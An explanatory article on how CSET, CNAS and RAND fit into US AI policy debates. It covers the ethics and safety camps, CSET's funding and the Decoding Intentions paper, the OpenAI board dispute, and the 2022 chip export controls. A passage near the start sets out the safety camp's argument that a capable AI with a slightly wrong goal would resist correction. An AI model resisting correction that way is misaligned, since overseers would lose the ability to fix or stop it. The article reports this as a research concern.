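# National-security think tanks in AI policy: CSET, CNAS and RAND between the ethics and safety camps

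## The two camps and the institutions that fit neither

The RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are American research institutes that advise the US government on defence, foreign rivals and new technology. Much of their work is now about artificial intelligence, including which chips American firms should be allowed to sell to China, how AI companies should protect their models, and what a terrorist could learn from a chatbot.

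Most accounts of AI policy describe only two camps. Researchers and advocates in the ethics camp prioritise AI's present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. The safety camp prioritises catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI (existential risks are those of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). An institute that starts from rivalry with China does not obviously belong to either camp. Some observers therefore speak of a third, national-security camp, which judges AI primarily by its effect on state power, war, espionage and the contest with China. It is unclear whether its supposed members have enough in common to count as a camp.

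### What the two camps fear and ask for

The ethics camp grew out of work on biased data and unfair automated decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. On this view, a hiring program that marks down women's résumés is repeating at scale the inequality of the labour market it learned from, rather than malfunctioning in a narrow sense. Better code alone will not fix this, so the camp asks government for disclosure, legal accountability when automated decisions hurt people, and protection for the low-paid workers who clean and label the data.

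The safety camp descends from theorists such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would follow if machines outdid people at nearly everything. A system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The camp's central fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system. The argument is that nobody knows how to write down human values exactly, so a capable system may pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. If the system is capable enough, the argument continues, it will resist correction because correction would interfere with its goal. Many of the camp's members, and much of its money, come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in that movement prioritize existential risk.

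The two camps clashed publicly in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and official tracking of very capable systems and "large pools of computational capability".

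The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four disowned the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they wrote that harms come from the acts of people and companies, and that regulators should go after secrecy and exploitative labour. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. In May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk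 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

The two sides were closer on specific rules than their tone suggests. The four critics agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including marks that distinguish synthetic media from real media, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They objected to the letter's story about "powerful digital minds". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces the main disagreement to how likely it is that someone will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Safety people generally think this will happen, while ethics people put the chance of it in the foreseeable future at close to nil. Most of their other disagreements follow from this one. If the chance is negligible,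 every grant or hearing devoted to it takes money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, but if the chance is real, a programme confined to bias and privacy neglects a much larger danger.

Open quarrels of this kind are rare in the research literature, where the two sides mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers for how far each dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4 per cent as not engaging at all and only 32 papers as confrontational. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-author links in 6,442 conference papers joined people of the same camp. But their keyword method also counts just over half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, so the two communities may be less separate than that figure suggests. Neither collection would include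 a briefing written for a Senate committee, so the counts don't show where CSET, CNAS or RAND stand.

The border between the two camps has also shifted since 2023. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the definition of safety that now prevails among developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It covers loss of control, misuse, model security, and help with developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Defence analysts had been studying such weapons for decades before chatbots became a concern. Research on racial bias counts as ethics partly because this definition of safety leaves it out.

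### Maps with a place for the hawks

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in September 2023 that the AI debate had three factions. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* calls the safety camp "doomsayers" and the ethics camp "reformers". The third faction, the "warriors", talks about competitiveness and national security. Some warriors fear terrorists and criminals with access to weapons of mass destruction, and others fear that the United States will lose an arms race to China.

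Unlike the two-camp story, the map reflects that people who talk about "security" often want different things from people who talk about "safety", although the words sound alike. Schneier and Sanders also noticed early that security arguments change a regulatory debate, because a technology considered critical to defence tends to escape oversight and attract funding. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) develops this point, arguing that once policymakers treat AI leadership as national security, choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival, and regulation becomes very hard to defend.

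"Warriors" is the weakest of Schneier and Sanders's three categories. The warriors they name are mostly executives and investors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and none are think tanks. The essay treats security arguments largely as cover for commercial interest. Sometimes they are, but the national-security camp's best-known policy, export controls, costs American companies money. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, has called the controls on its sales to China "misguided", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, while CSET and RAND helped shape the thinking of the administration that imposed them. A category that includes both Nvidia's lobbyists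 and the people who want to stop its exports is too broad to be much use. Schneier and Sanders openly side with the reformers, which may explain why they describe the other two groups less precisely.

Other maps place the same hawks differently. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, sorts people into realists, doomers and boosters. Realists worry about what powerful humans will do with AI. That puts Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, who worry about China, in one group with Gebru and Kate Crawford, who worry about large technology companies. All four see a danger in how a person or institution might use AI, even if AI never develops goals of its own.

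*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, instead sorts views by their forecasts. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first state or company to build superintelligent AI will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent military advantage. The "extinction doctrine" shares nearly the same forecast of speed and power but holds that the winner could not control what it had built. The "replacement doctrine" covers everyone who expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning economics or geopolitics. Under this scheme, a hawk who expects superintelligence is close to the safety camp and differs from it only over whether the builders will find a method of control in time. The researchers work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two London organisations in the safety camp, which helps explain their focus on control, but the distinction is still useful.

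Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, divides the security community into three groups in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025). Sprinters believe AGI is close and that the country which gets it first will keep the lead for good. They would spend heavily on data centres, hoard advanced chips, deny them to China, and if necessary give up a new fighter or submarine to pay for it. Marathoners expect AI to spread unevenly, industry by industry, so they think adoption matters more than having the best model. They care about running costs, batteries, the electricity grid and partners such as India. Skeptics suspect a bubble and would rather buy ships and missiles. They also doubt the value of chip controls that allies enforce, partly because they would be happy to see China overspend on AI.

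In August 2025, Webster recommended the marathon, with preparations for a sprint, because he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term. His lists of who holds each view are more informative than the recommendation. He counts Ben Buchanan, who worked at CSET before advising the Biden White House, as a sprinter; William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst on China, as a marathoner; and Gary Marcus, who also signed the pause letter, as a skeptic. A sprinter and a skeptic at the same institution can disagree about nearly every budget line, so the label "national security" is a fair guide to what people are afraid of losing but a poor guide to how far they think the technology will go.

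### How a national-security think tank works

A think tank tries to get its analysts' conclusions to legislators and regulators because it cannot pass laws or issue rules itself. Its funding comes from several sources, and each influences the work differently.

Government contracts are the oldest source of funding for these think tanks. An agency pays for research on a question and sometimes classifies the results. A federally funded research and development centre works more closely with the government. An outside organisation runs the centre, and a government agency sponsors it for years at a time to do work that neither civil servants nor ordinary contractors could do as well. Its analysts get unusual access to official data, and in exchange the centre accepts limits on competing with private firms for other federal work. RAND runs three of these centres for the Defense Department, one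 each for the Secretary's office, the Army and the Air Force.

Donors allow an institute to study questions that no agency has asked. The funding note in RAND's *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, and signed the latter's pause letter. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. That can be true while donors still influence which questions RAND studies, since a gift for work on dangerous technology pays for more analysts of that subject.

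Findings reach officials through reports, private briefings and testimony. An analyst invited by a congressional committee files a written statement and takes questions in public, which gives staff members drafting a bill an expert on record to cite. But the surest route is for the government to employ the analyst. Daniel Remler led AI policy in the State Department's technology envoy's office before CNAS hired him and published his *Red Lines* (2026), on the risks of China's advanced AI. Moves from think tanks into government are just as common when a new administration fills its posts. Some analysts also go on secondment, taking a temporary government post while a university or think tank keeps paying them. Advice on AI therefore often comes from people who have held, or expect to hold, the same jobs as the officials they advise. They know what an office can do, but they may be slow to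 propose anything that would prevent them from being hired there.

RAND is the oldest and by far the largest of the three. It began as a research project for the Army Air Forces at the end of the Second World War and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948. Its mathematicians and economists became known for their work on game theory and the strategy of nuclear deterrence, and it later expanded into health, education and other fields. It received large grants for work on AI in 2023.

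Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded CNAS in 2007. Both took senior posts under President Obama two years later, and the centre has supplied officials to Washington ever since. Its funders have included defence contractors, technology companies and foundations. CNAS's *Sharper* (2023) collected its experts' work on AI, and its opening questions included whether to create an international watchdog, how to regulate cutting-edge models, and whether America could win the AI race. The safety camp was also asking the first two questions that summer, but would not have asked the third in those terms.

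CSET, at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, with a founding grant from Open Philanthropy. It set out to be more technical than other think tanks, translating Chinese documents and assembling its own data on talent, investment and chips. Helen Toner, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, took credit for a wider change in Washington, citing the large emerging-technology programme RAND has built and the increase in translation and data work at CSIS, another institute. Matheny became RAND's president in 2022.

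### Why compute became the lever

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train and run it, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Anyone who gets hold of the data, the algorithms or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can copy them. Chips, however, are physical objects that have to be made in a factory, shipped across a border and housed in a building that uses a lot of electricity.

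*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute useful for governing AI. Compute is detectable, because a big training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can regulate those firms can see who is building large systems, steer capacity towards some users, and enforce a prohibition on others.

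The national-security camp had particular reasons to like the idea. Export control law and the officials who administer it already existed, and restricting sales abroad required no new regulator for AI at home and no agreement about bias or extinction. But according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea began with AI alignment researchers, who wanted to prevent misuse by anyone, and narrowed in Washington in 2021 and 2022 to a policy against one country. The essay is hostile to that policy and blames former CSET officials for much of it. Its chronology still fits the sources of the idea, since Sastry's co-authors came largely from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge, and the pause letter had also called for tracking large pools of compute.

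Both camps want to control AI chips, but for different purposes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes gathering the chips into monitored data centres and forbidding training above a fixed threshold of compute. Rival states would inspect one another, since none will hold back for long without proof that the others are doing the same. Denying China chips, by contrast, is meant to keep it behind and does not require its consent. The Cairo Review's critic argues that denial has destroyed the trust that mutual restraint would need. A defender of denial could reply that a state cannot use its control over chips in negotiations after giving that control up, and that inspectors would later have to find any chips sold today.

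Compute controls also become less effective over time, and caps on training weaken faster than policies that deny chips to a rival country. Barnett estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the low rate, a result that now takes 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five. At the high rate, it would need fewer than 30 after two years. A fixed cap on training therefore cannot work for long. Denial can work for longer because, if efficiency gains reach both countries, the one with more chips still stays ahead. Neither policy deals well with the use of models after training, since a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a growing view that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their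 own to regulate AI.

### Four questions

Each of the maps above sorts people by a single test, and each groups the hawks with a different set of people. Four questions are more useful for classifying an institution: which harm does it put first, which remedy does it propose, who funds its work, and who listens to it?

Two institutes can both want chips counted because they fear different things, so agreement on a remedy proves little about a shared purpose. Funding is just as easy to over-interpret. Open Philanthropy has funded CSET and RAND. Under its new name, it is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that ran a long attack on the AI race narrative, which the article said CSET and RAND had helped to spread. A grant shows what a donor wanted someone to study, but one has to read the studies to learn whether it changed their conclusions.

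Maps of opinion leave out who listens, which may matter most. The longer version of Amadori and colleagues' paper, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), quotes Axios reporters on their private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation came back to China.

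## CSET: a research centre founded with a $55 million grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University, in Washington, to launch CSET. Georgetown announced it as the largest centre in the United States devoted to AI and policy. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the heading it later used for its funding of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Yet CSET looked more like a national-security think tank than a safety group. Its director had run IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, its lead analyst had followed Chinese science for the CIA, and its intended readers were officials working on defence and foreign policy.

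### Why a funder worried about AI chose security

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains why the foundation made the grant. The foundation expected that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would increasingly ask governments to act. A large funding decision or a new regulation might then raise or lower the danger, depending on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Good advice to officials therefore looked valuable even to a funder with no particular policy in mind.

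The choice of security officials owed much to *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had written for CNAS. Danzig argued that people in national security pursue technological superiority and mistake it for safety. A lead over a rival does nothing to prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system although no single part shows them. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy put arms races in this class, along with "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early because it fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack. The foundation counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks from advanced AI, and thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. It had already paid for outreach about Danzig's report, so its interest in reaching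 the security establishment predates CSET.

Jason Matheny made the plan credible. Before his intelligence career, he worked in global health for years, contributed to a World Bank publication on disease control in developing countries, and co-founded New Harvest, which supports research on growing meat from animal cells. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the national AI research strategy the White House released in 2016, and later joined the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is close to a definition of effective altruism. It also asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him, on background, and concluded that they respected him. It was looking for someone with both qualities and thought he combined them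 "to a unique degree".

Most of the founding team came from national security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology from open sources. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber operations policy at the Pentagon, and Ben Buchanan taught the politics of cybersecurity at Georgetown. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, was the clearest link to the donor, Open Philanthropy. She had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI as an analyst there, then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

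The foundation also published its doubts. It wrote that the risks of advanced AI were so speculative that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter and provoking regulation too early. The case for the grant also depended so heavily on Matheny that the foundation would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House about two years later, and in August 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million.

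No one who published doubts raised the possibility that CSET would come to serve the contest for superiority that Danzig had warned about. Its best-known studies concern AI chips and the Chinese military, and in 2025 it called its first spring symposium *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. A defender of the grant could answer that officials listen to warnings about accidents only from people they trust on China. That is a reasonable theory, but it means CSET must do a great deal of work on China before it can test whether officials listen to the warnings.

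### Who has paid for CSET

Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funding, through three grants made in the centre's first three years. It gave $55 million at the founding, $8 million in January 2021 and then $38.9 million over three years, for a total of $101.9 million. CSET described the last increase as $42 million and put its total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Press accounts often give $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which matches the first grant plus $42 million and seems to leave out the $8 million.

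Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, thought this funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without the short-term deliverables a government contract would require. It also left the centre vulnerable if a single donor changed its mind, and in CSET's *2023 Annual Report* Murdick promised to diversify its funding.

CSET has since gained more donors. Its *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. The band from $1 million to just under $10 million includes Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Craig Falls, an individual donor. Microsoft, Apple, the defence contractor Leidos and a safety fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, are in lower bands. Danzig and Nvidia have each given a small sum, although Nvidia opposes the chip controls that CSET's researchers helped to shape.

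CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among its 2025 donors. Falls and Google.org each gave at least $1 million that year, and Eric Schmidt, the NobleReach Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The minimums for all the bands add up to about $2.4 million, whereas the three Open Philanthropy grants averaged more than $14 million a year if spread over 2019 to 2025. This does not prove that CSET's budget collapsed, because the top band has no upper limit and a centre can spend in one year what a donor gave in an earlier one. But CSET in 2026 can no longer assume that a single foundation will cover its costs, and it now relies more on technology companies and their founders.

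Toner took over from Murdick on 2 September 2025, as CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) records. She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but by that August her CSET staff profile, *Helen Toner*, described her as executive director. Cara LaPointe joined as director of analysis in the autumn of 2025. A new advisory board includes Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden. The centre had more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021. Its latest annual report gives no headcount but describes seven research teams, covering applications of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, data, governance, the workforce and foreign technology.

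### Translations, datasets and short briefs

Much of what US policymakers want to know about Chinese AI is public, but it is in Chinese and scattered across thousands of documents. CSET translates policy papers and technical writing and makes the English versions public. Its analysts also study large sets of records. For example, they read nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards to see which companies were selling AI to the army.

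The data team runs a set of public tools called the Emerging Technology Observatory. The largest, the Map of Science, clusters related research papers so users can see which subjects are growing and where the researchers are. A second tool traces the supply chain for advanced chips, including the steps where China still lags. A third, PATHWISE, compares where cyber and AI workers train with where employers want to hire them. In 2026 the team began Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract details from scientific papers and spot new fields early.

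Busy officials will not use a database, so analysts condense the findings into a brief with recommendations, which they often shorten again. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* condenses a long paper on signalling into six lessons on a single page. Staff also brief officials in private and testify. Toner testified before a congressional commission on China in June 2019, within months of the centre's opening. By August 2021 CSET had produced more than 120 reports, and the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had all cited its research.

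CSET chooses research topics based partly on policymakers' questions and partly on its own judgement of where more data would help. It says that it does not advocate policies, though its publications may include a researcher's view of how to promote security. The distinction can be hard to see, as when Congress considered barring states from regulating AI in 2025. Three CSET analysts wrote in The Hill that a moratorium would stifle innovation and endanger national security, and that state rules build the institutions that AI governance depends on. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had worried that CSET would bring about regulation too soon.

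### Work on AI safety

CSET has published technical work on safety since its early years. Its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* explains to officials the machine-learning research on the causes of unintended behaviour in AI systems and tools to prevent it. The first paper is an overview. The second covers robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unfamiliar or someone has tampered with them. The third covers interpretability, the attempt to find out why a model produced a given output. The fourth, on specification, is closest to the safety camp's central fear, because it explains how a system can do exactly what its designers asked for and still not do what they wanted. The fifth, published in June 2024, covers whether a model can reliably estimate its own uncertainty.

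The papers are primers that treat these problems as faults in current systems, which an army or a hospital might buy. A related brief argued that AI accidents would do more harm as governments and companies used machine learning more widely. This is a narrower worry than loss of control, but the engineering problems overlap. Toner also ran a CSET programme of technical research grants worth several million dollars. One grant supported a Stanford laboratory's study of how to measure the reliability of machine-learning systems.

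By August 2021, four of the centre's more than 120 reports, or about 3 per cent, dealt with safety. These were three papers in the series and the brief on accidents. The share would be higher if safety included the cybersecurity of AI, and the count leaves out the research grants. Even so, a CSET report was far more likely to cover Chinese talent programmes or the market for chips.

CSET's work on automated AI research is closer to the safety camp's concerns. Leading companies now use their own models to speed up research and development, so each generation of AI helps to build the next. If this process became self-reinforcing, AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone could test or regulate them. CSET held a closed workshop on the subject in the summer of 2025 and published the results in January 2026 as *When AI Builds AI*. The experts disagreed strongly about how far automation would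 go. The report identifies where they unexpectedly agreed, their real disputes, and the data that would help to settle them.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, builds on CSET's findings and proposes that developers disclose how well AI can automate particular research tasks, how far each company has got in automating its own research, and what incidents have occurred. In the CSET report for 2025, Toner named the security and governance of frontier AI as a subject for expansion. It is the last of four listed priorities, after the American and Chinese technology industries, the government's own use of AI, and Project ATLAS.

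### *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023, CSET published its most notorious paper, *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. *Decoding Intentions* began as a study of how rival powers might avoid misreading each other, and it examines how a government or company can convince others that it means what it says about AI.

A reckless actor can promise to be careful as easily as a responsible one. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will lose money, reputation or political standing if it breaks its word. Such a signal is informative when a sincere sender would accept that loss but a bluffer would not. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four mechanisms for sending costly signals, which differ in when the sender incurs the loss and whether it can recover any of it.

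With tied hands, the sender makes a public commitment and faces a penalty only if it breaks it. A company that promises to test its models before release risks embarrassment if it skips the tests, as does a government that votes for a rule in an international body and then breaks it. The sender bears sunk costs at the start, whatever happens later. Examples are building large testing facilities and requiring developers to license and register their algorithms. Installment costs come later and continue for as long as the commitment lasts, as when a state agrees to years of verification or to accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can offset them through its later conduct. For instance, a developer that spends heavily on making its models easier to interpret may recover some of the expense if the models prove more dependable.

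The paper applied this scheme to military AI, to the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and to companies releasing large language models. It warned that signals can misfire. Tying AI to human rights shows Washington's commitment to those values, but may alienate partners who do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies may also weigh costs differently from governments, so foreign officials can easily misread what a company does. The paper advised governments to rehearse signals in exercises with allies and to discuss them with competitors, citing as a precedent the hotline between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The danger throughout is inadvertent escalation, one of the emergent effects that Open Philanthropy had cited in 2019, and in this respect *Decoding Intentions* resembles the advice the foundation originally hoped to fund. Two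 months later CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) introduced an article in which Daniels applied the idea to President Biden's executive order on AI.

The trouble came from the case study on companies. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, a long account of the model's risks and testing. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged that researchers valued the card but that it largely failed as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a model that its customers already used widely. Competitors took it as a signal to speed up, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. The three thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright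 and the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, both of which are complaints made by the ethics camp.

The paper judged Anthropic more favourably. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something of similar ability, and so, in the paper's words, avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The paper classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic could not recover the business and attention it gave up by waiting. This reading assumes that Claude was ready and that Anthropic delayed it out of caution. Outsiders could not easily check either point, which makes the delay a weaker signal than the theory requires.

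### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Since 2021, Toner had sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. CSET requires its staff to disclose outside roles that overlap with their work and, where necessary, to add disclosures to reports or withdraw from projects. Those rules protect CSET's readers, but they do not cover how freely a company director may criticise the company in public.

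Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought Toner had gone too far. According to *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account that appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he called her to say that the paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data at the time. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded her and that he and Toner disagreed about the damage.

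Accounts of what happened next differ. People who knew of the conversations told the newspaper that Altman phoned other directors and said that Tasha McCauley, a director who was also an adjunct scientist at RAND, wanted Toner off the board. When the others asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations quite differently. McCauley testified about the matter at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had misstated her intentions to another director. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the verdict did not settle this dispute because Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit.

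Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later voted to remove Altman, but he also criticised the paper. In sworn testimony described in *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), he called it a strange thing for Toner to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He had at one point told Altman that he supported removing her. The deposition also explored Toner's connection with Anthropic. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure there, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. This connection explains why praise for Anthropic aroused suspicion inside OpenAI, but it is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic or Open Philanthropy influenced the paper.

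The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, after a vote the day before. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports Toner's explanation that Altman lied to other directors after the paper appeared to try to push her out. She said the board was by then "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. The directors had other grievances. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book, recounts that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had assembled a document for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

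On this evidence, the paper was only one cause of the dismissal. It started a quarrel that gave directors who already distrusted Altman another reason to distrust him. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner gave up her board seat. The episode also publicly linked CSET to the safety camp, which its reports on China had never done.

### From CSET to the White House

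Two members of CSET's founding team had already gone into government. Matheny held several senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, before he took over RAND. While at the White House, he brought in Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy.

Buchanan came on secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and certain non-profit organisations for posts that are otherwise hard to fill. The two sides agree how to divide the cost, so the agency may repay all of it, or the university or its donors may bear it.

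The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records released under the Freedom of Information Act showing that Matheny hired Buchanan. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his time in the White House.

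The newspaper bases its case for a conflict of interest on a series of connections. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was a major investor in Anthropic's first financing round of $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan then helped design the limits on chip sales to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar complaint about seconded AI staff in 2024.

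The links may all be accurate, but they do not show that anyone gave instructions. Anthropic's appeal came years after Buchanan had begun work on the controls, and their shared preference in 2025 cannot show who influenced whom in 2021. The Washington Examiner concedes that ties to CSET do not mean the centre or its donors dictated its former employees' opinions, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

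The records show that Matheny chose a colleague from the centre he had founded, which raises a more ordinary question about hiring. The donor's influence on who advises the government can be explained without a leaked instruction, because Open Philanthropy paid to increase the supply of a certain kind of expert and the government hired from it. In 2019 the foundation listed preparing people for "key roles within the policy community" among the centre's goals. Two years later CSET was advertising that its former staff worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

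Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. He added that President Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

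## The 2022 controls on AI chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and said it would refuse most applications. Ben Buchanan, who had left CSET for the White House in 2021, helped design the controls, and CSET had been publishing arguments for controls since 2019. But CSET's main paper on the subject advised Washington to keep allowing chip sales to ordinary Chinese companies, while the rule cut those companies off from the most advanced chips.

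### From AI models back to lithography machines

The case for the controls starts with how much compute advanced AI needs. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, noted that training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million. Khan and Mann focused on hardware because software, data and algorithms were poor targets for controls.

The hardware has to be specialised and recent. An ordinary processor does calculations largely one after another, while an AI chip does many identical calculations at once and saves transistors by using less precise numbers. Khan and Mann estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient. Older AI chips have larger transistors and use more electricity, so a developer relying on them would pay at least ten times as much for the same work. A country that could not buy the newest chips could still train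 models, but each one would cost far more or take far longer.

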